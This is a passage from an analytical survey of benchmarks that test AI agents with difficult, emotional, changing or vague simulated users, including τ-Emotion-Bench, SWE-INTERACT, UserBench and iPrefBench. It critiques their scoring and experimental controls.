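| Impatience | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| Impossible requests | 26.7% | 54.1% |
| Small talk | 22.7% | 46.6% |

On τ-bench, incomplete messages lowered the average success rate by only 2 points, compared with RUT-Bench's 19-point drop. The benchmarks differ in tasks, models and kinds of omission, so the two drops can't be compared exactly, but the gap suggests that a vague first message does much less harm if the user can fill in the details later.

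The loss on MultiWOZ was larger, at 11.5 points. Shim and colleagues link this to the fact that agents on MultiWOZ have to look up function descriptions, while agents on τ-bench start with a full description of every function. When users wrote incomplete messages, agents on MultiWOZ more often called functions with argument names that did not exist.

Small talk lowered performance the most, partly because agents more often failed to make a booking or a necessary call. The test also limits agents to 30 steps, and every reply to the user uses one. GPT-4.1-nano often ignored the small talk, so users complained and it had too few steps left to finish. A higher limit might reduce these failures, although a real customer would also have limited patience.

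The results for impatience probably understate how much anger affects an agent. The impatient user becomes angry only after a failure or a delay, so a conversation that goes well may contain no anger. RUT-Bench's hostile script stays hostile whatever the agent does. All five of Shim and colleagues' agents apologized much more to impatient users, and those that apologized most tended to lose more tasks. The apologies used up steps without solving the problem.

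Two difficult behaviors together could reduce task completion more than their separate effects would suggest. GPT-4.1-mini completed 45.5% of τ-bench tasks with cooperative users, 45.1% with impatient users and 45.4% with users who sent incomplete messages. It completed 38.1% when users were both impatient and sent incomplete messages. Each difficult version in RUT-Bench adds only one behavior, so the benchmark could miss this kind of effect.

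The simulator's software affects task difficulty, as does the description of the user. For comparison, Shim and colleagues told a model to play a difficult user without the extra software. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of tasks when this simpler user made small talk and sent incomplete messages, and 76.1% when the full simulator did. Nine human raters preferred the full simulator's behavior about 70% of the time, which suggests that unnatural dialogue did not cause the greater difficulty.

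Training with difficult users also helped. Shim and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on successful MultiWOZ conversations. When its training data included only cooperative users, the model completed 91.6% of tasks for cooperative users but 61.2% when users made impossible requests. Adding equal amounts of all four difficult behaviors raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%. Training on masked replies, described earlier, gave no such gain. This may be because Shim and colleagues' model learned from examples of agents handling the difficulty successfully, while the masked training mainly rewarded the final result.

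### Emotional customers who can walk away

In Shim and colleagues' test, even an angry customer stays until the agent has all the information. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), the simulated customer can say it is dissatisfied and end the conversation if the agent asks too many unnecessary questions or makes too little progress. The attempt then fails, even if the agent could have completed the task.

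The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 580 tasks in ten areas, including airlines, banking and telehealth. For each task, a language model describes how the customer would probably feel. Software matches this description to one of 594 combinations of emotion, politeness, urgency and trust. The 22 emotions range from frustration and dread to excitement and relief. The simulated customer receives written instructions for expressing the chosen combination, but its request to the agent stays the same.

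Excitement and peace were the two most common emotions in the training conversations that Singh and colleagues selected from the same system, so the emotional customers are not necessarily angry.

Each task has only one emotional version, so comparing angry customers with happy ones also means comparing different tasks. Each task also has a neutral version, so agents could be tested on the same task with a neutral and an emotional customer. But the main comparison of models uses only the emotional versions. Singh and colleagues conclude that agents do substantially worse with emotional customers, but those scores alone can't establish this, because some of the tasks would be hard with a calm customer too.

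As in *UserProxyBench*, success rates depended heavily on which model played the customer. When Qwen3-235B played the customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest success rate, 55.9%, and GLM-5.3 reached 51.9%. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 77.5% and GLM-5.3 took the lead with 78.6%. Being from the same model family as GLM-5.2 may have helped GLM-5.3.

The change was even larger in telecom. GLM-5.3 completed two of the 70 telecom tasks in all three attempts with the Qwen customer and 28 with the GLM customer. But Singh and colleagues note that the same four models were strongest with both customers.

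A language model reviewed 6,961 failed RUT-Bench conversations and confirmed only 124 errors by the simulated customer. Yet replacing the Qwen customer removed about half of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's failures. The Qwen customer may have followed its instructions in a way that made it harder to help, or it may have made errors that the review missed. The reviewer was the same Qwen model, so it could easily have shared the customer's misunderstandings.

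According to the same reviewer, most failures had little to do with how agents responded to emotion. The most common fault was misreading the customer's request or a tool result, at 15.9%, followed by taking actions in the wrong order, at 13.7%. Neglecting the customer's feelings accounted for less than 1.7% of failures in every area. Like RUT-Bench's results with clear users, this suggests that the main difficulty is carrying out the task, although a language model assigned the causes here too.

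More empathy did not reliably improve the results. When agents wrote empathetic replies, they also asked more follow-up questions, and they succeeded less often with happy customers. Empathy may not have caused these failures, since an agent may be more likely to offer sympathy when a conversation is already going badly.

Singh and colleagues also used the walkaway rule to choose training examples, keeping only conversations in which the agent completed the task and the customer did not leave dissatisfied. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 24.4% to 38.1%. The walkaway rule may have contributed little to this gain, because the requirement to complete the task was enough to exclude most of the rejected conversations. Of 7,048 attempts, 526 ended with a dissatisfied customer, while 3,799 others failed. Comparing this model with one trained on all the completed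 tasks, including any that a customer abandoned too early, would show whether the rule itself teaches agents to ask better questions.

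## Intentions that change: turning single-turn tests into dialogues

RUT-Bench's goal-switching users mention a competing request, then return to the original one. Real users may also change their minds for good, or finish one job and move on to another that builds on it. Writing dialogues like these by hand takes a lot of work because each needs its own reference answer, so researchers have looked for ways to turn existing single-turn tests into dialogues while keeping the original answers.

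### Splitting a request across turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues cut complete requests into pieces called shards. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, then reveals one fact per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would give three hours instead of five.

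Laban and colleagues found that the average score of 15 models fell by 39% when requests arrived in pieces over several turns. One of the six task types uses function calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, and on it GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%. When all the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The researchers found that models guess too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

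The problem persists in newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured losses of 14 to 22 points in five models, with GPT-5.6 Luna losing the least. They also replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the final message again. Function-call scores rose by 22 points on average, while programming scores fell by 13. Premature calls seem to mislead an agent later, whereas an early draft of a program can be useful.

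In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame models' failures on ambiguous fragments and a simulated user who doesn't correct wrong assumptions, and argue that the context lacks information the model needs. But when a second model rewrote the conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2's function-call score rose from 35.6% to 76.2%, compared with 90.2% for the original request. The second model had general rules for rewriting but no access to the original request, so most of the necessary information must have been in the conversation.

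In all these tests, the user wants the same thing throughout. The user adds details but never changes one or moves to another task.

### A request that changes

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, published in July 2026, adds both kinds of change. In it, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) describe the user's intent at turn *t* as four items:

*Iₜ* = (*fₜ*, *Cₜ*, *Cₜ*ʳᵉᵛ, *yₜ*)

Here *fₜ* is the function the user wants, *Cₜ* is the set of its arguments with their current values, *Cₜ*ʳᵉᵛ is the part of that set the user has revealed so far, and *yₜ* is the correct answer. The intent can change in three ways:

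- **Reveal.** The user states another argument. The function and its arguments stay the same, but the revealed set grows.
- **Revision.** The user changes the value of an argument the agent already knows.
- **Switch.** The user moves to a different function. Any arguments the two functions share keep their values.

Tack and colleagues build each dialogue backward from a single-turn request with a known answer, which becomes the user's final intent. A language model then generates the earlier turns, including wrong values for the user to correct and other tasks for the user to finish first. Since the dialogue ends with the original intent, the original checker can score the agent's last answer.

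Suppose the original request is "Book a table for two at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn at 7 pm." The model might replace Brooklyn with Queens and 7 pm with 1 pm, and invent a restaurant search as the earlier task. The dialogue could then run as follows:

| Turn | User's message | Change | What the user has revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Find me a good restaurant in Queens." | Start | Find: Queens |
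| 2 | "I forgot to mention, I'm vegan." | Reveal | Find: Queens, vegan |
| 3 | "Wait, I need to correct that. Make it Brooklyn." | Revision | Find: Brooklyn, vegan |
| 4 | "Now book me a table there." | Switch | Book: Brooklyn, vegan |
| 5 | "It's for two people, at 1 pm." | Reveal | Book: Brooklyn, vegan, two people, 1 pm |
| 6 | "Sorry, I meant 7 pm." | Revision | Book: Brooklyn, vegan, two people, 7 pm |

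The wrong value must come before its correction, and the user can switch tasks only after revealing everything the current one needs. The last message contains only the new time, so the agent has to assemble the rest of the request from five earlier messages.

The benchmarks that Tack and colleagues converted don't involve bookings, so a revision never requires the agent to cancel one. Only the coding tasks have lasting effects, because edits made for an earlier task can remain in the code the agent finally submits.

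The user is scripted. Software assembles most messages from stock phrases, and for one benchmark a language model makes them sound more natural. GPT 5.1 wrote the invented histories and also checked them, for example by testing whether facts added for an earlier task would change the final answer.

### Single requests against changing ones

The main experiment uses two changes of each kind, which makes seven turns. It covers four benchmarks, two of which involve tools:

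- GSM8K (no tools): 200 school math problems.
- BIRD-SQL (no tools): 100 questions that the model turns into database queries.
- BrowseComp+ (tools): 100 research questions that require searching.
- SWE-Bench Verified (tools): 50 real software problems that the agent repairs by running commands.

The table shows the percentage solved by seven of the nine models, first as single requests and then as changing ones.

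| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
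| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

GPT 5.5's drop of 37 out of 200 problems on GSM8K is far too large to be chance, but its drop of three out of 50 tasks on SWE-Bench Verified could easily be.

All nine models lost 16 to 22 points on GSM8K. Such similar losses across model families could mean that the models share a weakness, or that some of the converted dialogues are ambiguous. Counting how many problems all nine failed, or asking people to solve the dialogues, would help distinguish between these explanations.

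The three zeros may reflect a limit on tool calls rather than an inability to follow a changing request. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, timed out after using all 100 tool calls allowed per turn. Fewer than 4% of the calls ran or edited code, and the rest explored the files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the limit more readily, so the researchers allowed them 200 calls, and DeepSeek's score did not fall. Until someone reruns the other models with the higher limit, the zeros should not count as failures to understand the user.

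### Which changes do the most harm

Tack and colleagues also tested the kinds of change separately. These are GPT 5.5's scores:

| Changes | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions, two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
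| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

On GSM8K, scores fell as the number of changes of any kind increased, and switches lowered them most. Models also did worse when a reveal or revision followed a switch than when they answered right after the switch. The added reveal or revision required them to combine details from before and after the switch.

Tack and colleagues conclude that models generally struggle more as the changes become more complex. GPT 5.5 shows this pattern clearly only on GSM8K. On BIRD-SQL, its score was higher with all six changes than with two switches alone. On BrowseComp+, its score fell 19 points with two reveals, more than with all six changes together. This may be because an agent that starts searching with too few details fills the conversation with irrelevant results, but the experiment did not test this.

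### Reminders, reasoning and training

A user in one BIRD-SQL dialogue says, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The agent has to remember that "them" means female customers in the Sokolov district born before 1950. Tack and colleagues added a correct summary of the current request to every message after the first. After two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for single requests. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to work out what the user wanted. Telling the model to list the relevant conditions before answering also helped, but less.

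A separate test on GSM8K supports the same conclusion. When GPT 5.1 had to state the user's current intent, an LLM judge marked its answer correct at least 96% of the time after reveals and revisions, compared with 89% after one switch and 82% after two.

Reasoning made little difference. GPT 5.1 solved 82% of the changing GSM8K problems with reasoning and 83% without it. Training looked more promising. Fewer than 50 training steps on converted math problems raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 64% to 76% without lowering its single-turn score. However, the training and test dialogues came from the same generator, so the model may have learned in part to recognize stock phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that."

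### What the comparison proves

Each pair of tests ends with the same intent and uses the same checker. But the dialogue version is also longer, spreads the request over several messages, adds other tasks and gives the agent a new allowance of tool calls on every turn, so the difference in scores combines all these effects.

For math, Tack and colleagues tested whether dialogue length explained the lower scores. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on four-turn dialogues with three changes. It scored 87.5% when three turns repeating earlier messages were added, but 82.0% when three more changes were added. Repetition may also have helped the model remember the request, so this control isn't perfect.

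*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converts math, coding, database, writing and function-call tasks in a similar way, but with a stronger control. The average score was 0.778 for single requests and 0.734 when the user gave the full request first and then sent neutral messages that changed nothing. When the request changed over the same number of turns, the score fell to 0.469, so extra turns alone explain little of the loss.

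The results for tool calls are less clear. On Zhang and colleagues' function-call tasks, also from the Berkeley leaderboard, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 65.7% to 70.5% as the dialogues contained more outdated and withdrawn details. In another test, the agent used live tools for tasks such as food delivery and travel. Changing requests lowered its partial credit by about 10 points but did not change how many tasks it fully completed. This loss disappeared when the user restated the final request at the end.

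Tack and colleagues control for length only in math, where no tool results accumulate. A similar control for SWE-Bench Verified would give the agent seven turns and the same call limit, but one unchanging request. Without it, readers can't separate the effect of a changing intent on the coding scores from that of a long, cluttered session.

Other tests build goal changes into the dialogue from the start. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes in airline bookings, compared with 48.6% for a Gemini model.

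### SWE-INTERACT: a developer who reviews the code

Scripted changes arrive on schedule, regardless of what the agent has done. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which Scale AI released in June, a simulated developer instead looks at the agent's work before deciding what to say next. *SWE-INTERACT* converts 75 difficult coding tasks from three existing benchmarks into dialogues.

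The simulated developer knows the full specification but opens with a short, vague request. The agent explores the code and proposes a plan, which the developer usually approves without much scrutiny. After the agent submits a first version, the developer searches the files and raises one problem at a time. In one task, the agent must let several data streams share a network connection. The developer first asks for a small change to how a session starts, then asks for corrections to the settings, the usage counters and the function that opens a stream. When the developer is satisfied, the original benchmark's tests and grading rules determine whether the agent succeeded.

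Raghavendra and colleagues based the developer's manner on SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. They chose its most common type of user, the "Expert Nitpicker", who writes short messages and cares about exact details. In one of the longest simulated sessions, the developer sent 27 messages and ran 332 commands to inspect the work, while the agent took more than 1,000 steps.

| Model | Full request | With the developer | Cost per attempt |
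|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The two strongest models in the test lost about half their successes. The scores with the developer are averages of two runs of each task, and the others come from one run. With so few tasks, the small drop for Sonnet could be due to chance.

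The best agents usually found out what the developer wanted. An LLM judge estimated that the final code from Opus, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet addressed more than 90% of the task's goals on average, but most of their attempts still failed the original tests. When GPT 5.5 classified the causes of failure across all five models, technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of its labels.

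Gradual disclosure also explains less of the drop than the design suggests. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a neutral developer who gives the requirements much more readily than the nitpicker, using the same model to play both. Opus solved 50.7% of tasks with the full request, 29.3% with the neutral developer and 22.7% with the nitpicker, so about three-quarters of the drop occurred even with the neutral developer. For GPT 5.5, the share was about four-fifths.

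One possible reason is that even a helpful simulated developer may leave out details when retelling a long specification. In one failed task, the tests called a function without a list of allowed websites and required it to use a built-in list, which the developer had never mentioned. Omissions like this made up about 12% of the failure labels, and Raghavendra and colleagues treat them as faults in the benchmark. Giving the agent the full original specification in the developer's first message would show how much of the loss comes from the retelling and how much from working with a reviewer.

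Developers also edit code themselves, which the simulated developer cannot do. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) inserted small edits that conflicted with the task while agents were working. Nine models lost 7.7 points on average, and Opus 4.8 lost fewer than two. In one example, the simulated user says they have tested the edit and asks the agent to keep it as written. An agent that does so can fail, because the tests still check the original request.

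## Needs and preferences the user never states

Users leave things out because they don't think of them or assume that anyone would know. Someone who wants a cinema ticket doesn't ask the agent to look up the showtimes first, and someone who always takes an aisle seat may not mention it. To score such requests, benchmark designers have to decide what the user left unstated. This is easy when the software allows only one way to complete the task, but much harder when it depends on the user's taste.

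### Steps the user doesn't mention

An implicit tool call is one that a request requires but does not mention. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants a name, a job title and a web link at the bottom of a 3.5 by 2 inch business card. The agent has a function that adds text to a card, but the function requires the ID of an existing card, so the agent must first create a blank card, which the user never asked for.

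Implicit calls are often lookups, but not always. In the conversations that Crouse and colleagues generated, about 57% of the opening calls had names containing words such as "get", "find" or "list", which suggests a lookup. Among the rest, calculations were the most common, followed by calls that create something.

The researchers wanted these conversations as training data for small models, but language models rarely wrote them unaided. A person would skip the step of creating the card, but a model that can see the list of calls tends to describe every one, even when told to leave some out. In one failed example, the user asks the agent to retrieve an insurance policy, determine its rank and attach it to a role, which reveals all three calls. According to Crouse and colleagues, smaller models are especially prone to this problem. One likely reason is that the writer has to separate what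 the agent must do from what the user would think to say.

In their method, a model writes a chain of tool calls before it writes the user's request. Later calls in the chain use the results of earlier ones. Software picks some of the earlier calls at random to hide, and the model writes a request that mentions only the others. A filter then rejects requests whose details follow the order of the calls too closely. The business-card request, for example, gives the text before the card's size, though the agent needs the size first. With the filter but without the instruction to hide particular calls, the model produced mismatches, such as a user who asks for the ID of the latest tweet and an agent that deletes the tweet.

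With these checks in place, a smaller model could write training conversations that were nearly as effective. A model trained on 2,000 conversations written by a 120-billion-parameter model scored 28.5% on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, compared with 26.4% when a 20-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations. The score was 24.5% when the training requests spelled out every call. About two-thirds of the drop from 28.5% to 24.5% came from the long-context tasks, where the score fell from 31% to 20%. The score fell 4 points on the base tasks and barely changed in the other two categories, so it is unclear whether the training taught a general skill of spotting unmentioned steps.

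The reference answer for the business card is easy to defend, because no agent can add text to a card that doesn't exist. Crouse and colleagues' cinema example is less clear. In the long version, the user tells the agent to check the showtimes and book the first one. In the short version, the user asks only for a ticket, and the agent still books the first showtime. The agent has to look up the showtimes, but it is guessing that the user wants the first one.

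### UserBench: a traveler who only hints

An earlier benchmark, *Tell Me More!* (2024), gave agents vague tasks and used notes on what each task left out to evaluate how well the agents understood the user's intention. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the details harder to extract. Its simulated traveler, played by GPT-4o, describes a trip in general terms and has two to four preferences about each part of it, such as the flight or the hotel, but never states them outright. A traveler who wants a direct flight might say "I always keep my schedule packed tight" and mention wanting to spend less time in transit.

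The traveler reveals at most one preference in response to each specific question. If the agent asks "Do you have any preferences for the car?", the traveler replies that the question is too vague. After three turns without a suitable question, the traveler volunteers a preference at random.

The agent then chooses from about 18 options for each part of the trip. Three satisfy all the preferences, ten violate at least one, and five are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. The cheapest suitable option earns 1 point, the other two earn 0.8, and the rest earn nothing. An agent that finds the cheapest suitable flight but picks an unsuitable hotel scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

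Qian and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences by asking, but only 26.3% of them. The traveler volunteered another 7.9%. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.329.

An agent that ignored the preferences, discarded the absurd options and picked at random from the other 13 would average (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/13 = 0.20. Five of the 11 models scored lower, partly because some of their searches failed. In a second setting, agents could submit several options for each part of the trip, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, while the share of preferences it uncovered by asking fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. Qian and colleagues reasonably conclude that the higher scores came more from guessing than from understanding the traveler.

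The traveler's rules also help explain why agents uncover only a small share of the preferences. Most people asked "Any preferences for the flight?" would name two or three things at once. In the largest scenarios, the agent needs 12 questions to uncover everything and has only 20 turns for those questions, its searches and its choices. But longer conversations did not consistently raise scores, so the turn limit can't be the main obstacle.

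### iPrefBench: when to infer and when to ask

UserBench gives the agent no record of the traveler's past, so the agent can learn preferences only through conversation. A personal assistant could also look at what its user has done before. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Apple released in October, tests whether agents correctly choose which of these sources to use.

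The agent operates a simulated iPhone by tapping and typing. The phone belongs to the fictional Jordan Avery, and its 26 apps contain past orders, messages, bookings and workouts. The agent receives a log of 3,051 of these events. A profile of 92 facts and preferences, drawn from the same data, guides the simulated user and the LLM judge, but the agent does not see it.

Each of the 130 tasks omits some details, and the designers label each one as either inferable or ask-only. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent should infer the restaurant from past bookings but ask for the time and the number of people, which depend on the occasion. The designers tried to choose ask-only values that differ from the app's default settings, so that an agent couldn't succeed by accepting the defaults.

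In 34 tasks, following the user's past habits is not enough. The user may ask for something unusual, the usual option may be unavailable, or the habit may have changed. One user says, "Start recording my usual morning workout." The log shows many morning runs, but the recent morning workouts are all bike rides. An agent failed by recording a run.

Each task has a rubric of about five criteria. Two typically concern actions, such as whether a restaurant reservation exists, and three concern details, such as whether it is for the right time. Claude Sonnet 5 judges each criterion from screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

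Two more measures cover the agent's questions. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked for. Precision is the share of its requests for information that revealed a new ask-only detail. If an agent asks which restaurant and what time, but not how many people, its recall and precision are both 1/2. The table gives percentages for six of the seven models tested.

| Model | Tasks completed | Actions | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall | Precision |
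|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

The agents carried out most actions but often got the details wrong, mainly because they asked the user too few questions. In one task, the user wanted a ride "with friends". The agent assumed a group of at most four and booked a car that was one seat too small. In another, it booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in, without treating them as a choice.

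Some ask-only details were probably easier to guess than the designers intended. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% right. The two figures are averaged differently, but even with the most generous allowance for this, about 16 of the 39 points must come from details Kimi never asked about.

More history helped the agents infer unstated details but did not help them ask questions. Given the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of inferable details right, compared with 35% with no history. But as Qwen saw more of the log, its recall for asking fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. It seems to have assumed more when it had more history, even about details that the log could not reveal.

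### Safety, privacy and changing circumstances

UserBench and iPrefBench mostly concern personal tastes and plans, while *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests expectations that many users share. For example, a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" does not want to lose the only copy of an important file, and someone who asks the agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier expects it to remove internal comments about pricing. The 205 scenarios also cover accessibility and other unstated goals.

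In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods to listen to a podcast. The phone plays stereo sound, so each person would hear only one channel, and the phone's audio balance is tilted heavily to the right. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch to mono, center the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound setting changes. As in ToolSandbox, the phone's settings help determine what the user needs, but here no failure alerts the agent to them, and ignoring them would only make the sound poor.

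GPT-5.2-pro did best of 16 models, meeting every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately selected difficult scenarios, so this score does not mean that the model would overlook an unstated need in half of ordinary requests. They had a model revise each scenario until an agent failed it, and they kept the scenario only if at least one leading model did badly and at least one passed. Requiring at least one pass offers some protection against impossible tasks.

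*VitaBench* adds requests that depend on the user's past, such as "order the same meal as last time". In some tasks, the agent must work out dietary restrictions from the user's old orders or replies. OpenAI's o3 did best on the tasks that combine food delivery, shopping and travel, completing 30% of them.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 56 fictional users a series of tasks, during which preferences appear, change or disappear. Some tasks involve preferences that depend on circumstances the agent has to check. For instance, a user might want to sit outside only in dry weather, so the agent has to check the weather before booking. Claude models completed 27.4% of these tasks, compared with an average of 46.0% for personalization.

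When Chen and colleagues gave models the user's true preferences for each task, Claude models averaged 51.2% and DeepSeek models 52.7%, up from 46.0% and 44.1% in the ordinary test. Most failures must therefore come from applying the preferences, from other parts of the task or from the scoring, rather than from failing to discover what the user likes.

### Who decides what the user wanted?

The designers wrote all the wishes of a fictional user such as Jordan Avery, so a reference answer can't be wrong about what that user wants. It can still be unfair if a sensible person with the same evidence would have reached a different conclusion. The benchmarks support their reference answers in different ways.

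| Test | Source of the answer | Support for it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit tool calls | What the functions need in order to run | No text without a card | Choices such as the showtime |
| UserBench | Preferences assigned to the traveler | The designers checked that each hint clearly implies its preference | Other readers may take a hint differently |
| iPrefBench | Habits in the log and hidden task details | Two rounds of human review | Real habits are less consistent |
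| Implicit Intelligence | What experts think users expect | Two independent experts had to agree with the draft | The experts saw the proposed answer |
| VitaBench | Requirements based on real requests | Human checks, with several solutions allowed | The designers still chose the requirements |

A stronger check would show people the request and the evidence, but not the answer, and ask what the user wanted. If nine out of ten gave the same answer, an agent that missed it would clearly have made a mistake. None of these benchmarks appears to include such a check. High agreement between a judge and human annotators doesn't replace it. In iPrefBench, the judge and annotators agreed on 95.7% of criteria, but both were applying rubrics that already contained the answer.

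One iPrefBench task shows why a blind check would be useful. The user says, "Book me a table for dinner tomorrow night", and asks for somewhere nice and Japanese. The agent books an izakaya, a Japanese pub, and leaves the seating preference blank. Ning and colleagues count this as an error because the user usually chooses bar seats at such places. But the bookings they print as evidence are all for two people, while this dinner is for three, and the user asked for a table. The seating error is therefore debatable, though the agent deserved to fail anyway because it also guessed the time and the number of people.

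When the log gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, iPrefBench's reviewers edited it until one answer was clear. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the cases real assistants would find hardest. An agent that does well has shown that it can recognize a consistent habit, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it can tell when a habit is too inconsistent to rely on.

*VitaBench* avoids part of the problem by checking requirements instead of one prescribed choice. For example, any restaurant that is close enough and serves vegetarian food can pass. This works better for preferences, because people are often happy with several options. But the designers must still be right that the user would insist on each requirement.

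### The price of a question

Ning and colleagues also told agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting a task. Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8% and its recall from 25.7% to 85.0%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. These percentages work out to 19 more completed tasks and about 111 more unnecessary requests for information, or roughly six per additional task.

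Whether that is a good trade depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the agent's guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the user *L*, and answering a question costs *c*. The agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If a question takes ten seconds to answer and a wrong booking takes ten minutes to fix, the agent should ask unless it is more than about 98% sure. If the mistake takes 20 seconds to fix, it should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. Recall and precision don't reflect this difference, because a question about flight dates counts as much as one about a minor setting. Confirming the usual restaurant also counts as unnecessary, even if the booking would be expensive to cancel.

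*Implicit Intelligence* goes further and doesn't let agents ask questions at all, on the grounds that many assistants work in the background. This can reward agents for presuming what users want. In one example, a user with impaired vision wants help setting up a video call with their grandmother, and the agent is also expected to turn on larger text, high contrast and voice guidance. Some users would be grateful, but others will already have set up their phone as they like it and would resent the changes. The agent could find out with a short question if it were allowed to ask.

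UserBench has the opposite bias, because its basic scoring doesn't penalize questions as long as the agent stays within the turn limit. This bias could also affect training, since *UserRL* (2025) uses the same simulated traveler to train agents. Unless that training penalizes unnecessary questions, it gives agents little incentive to learn when to stop asking.
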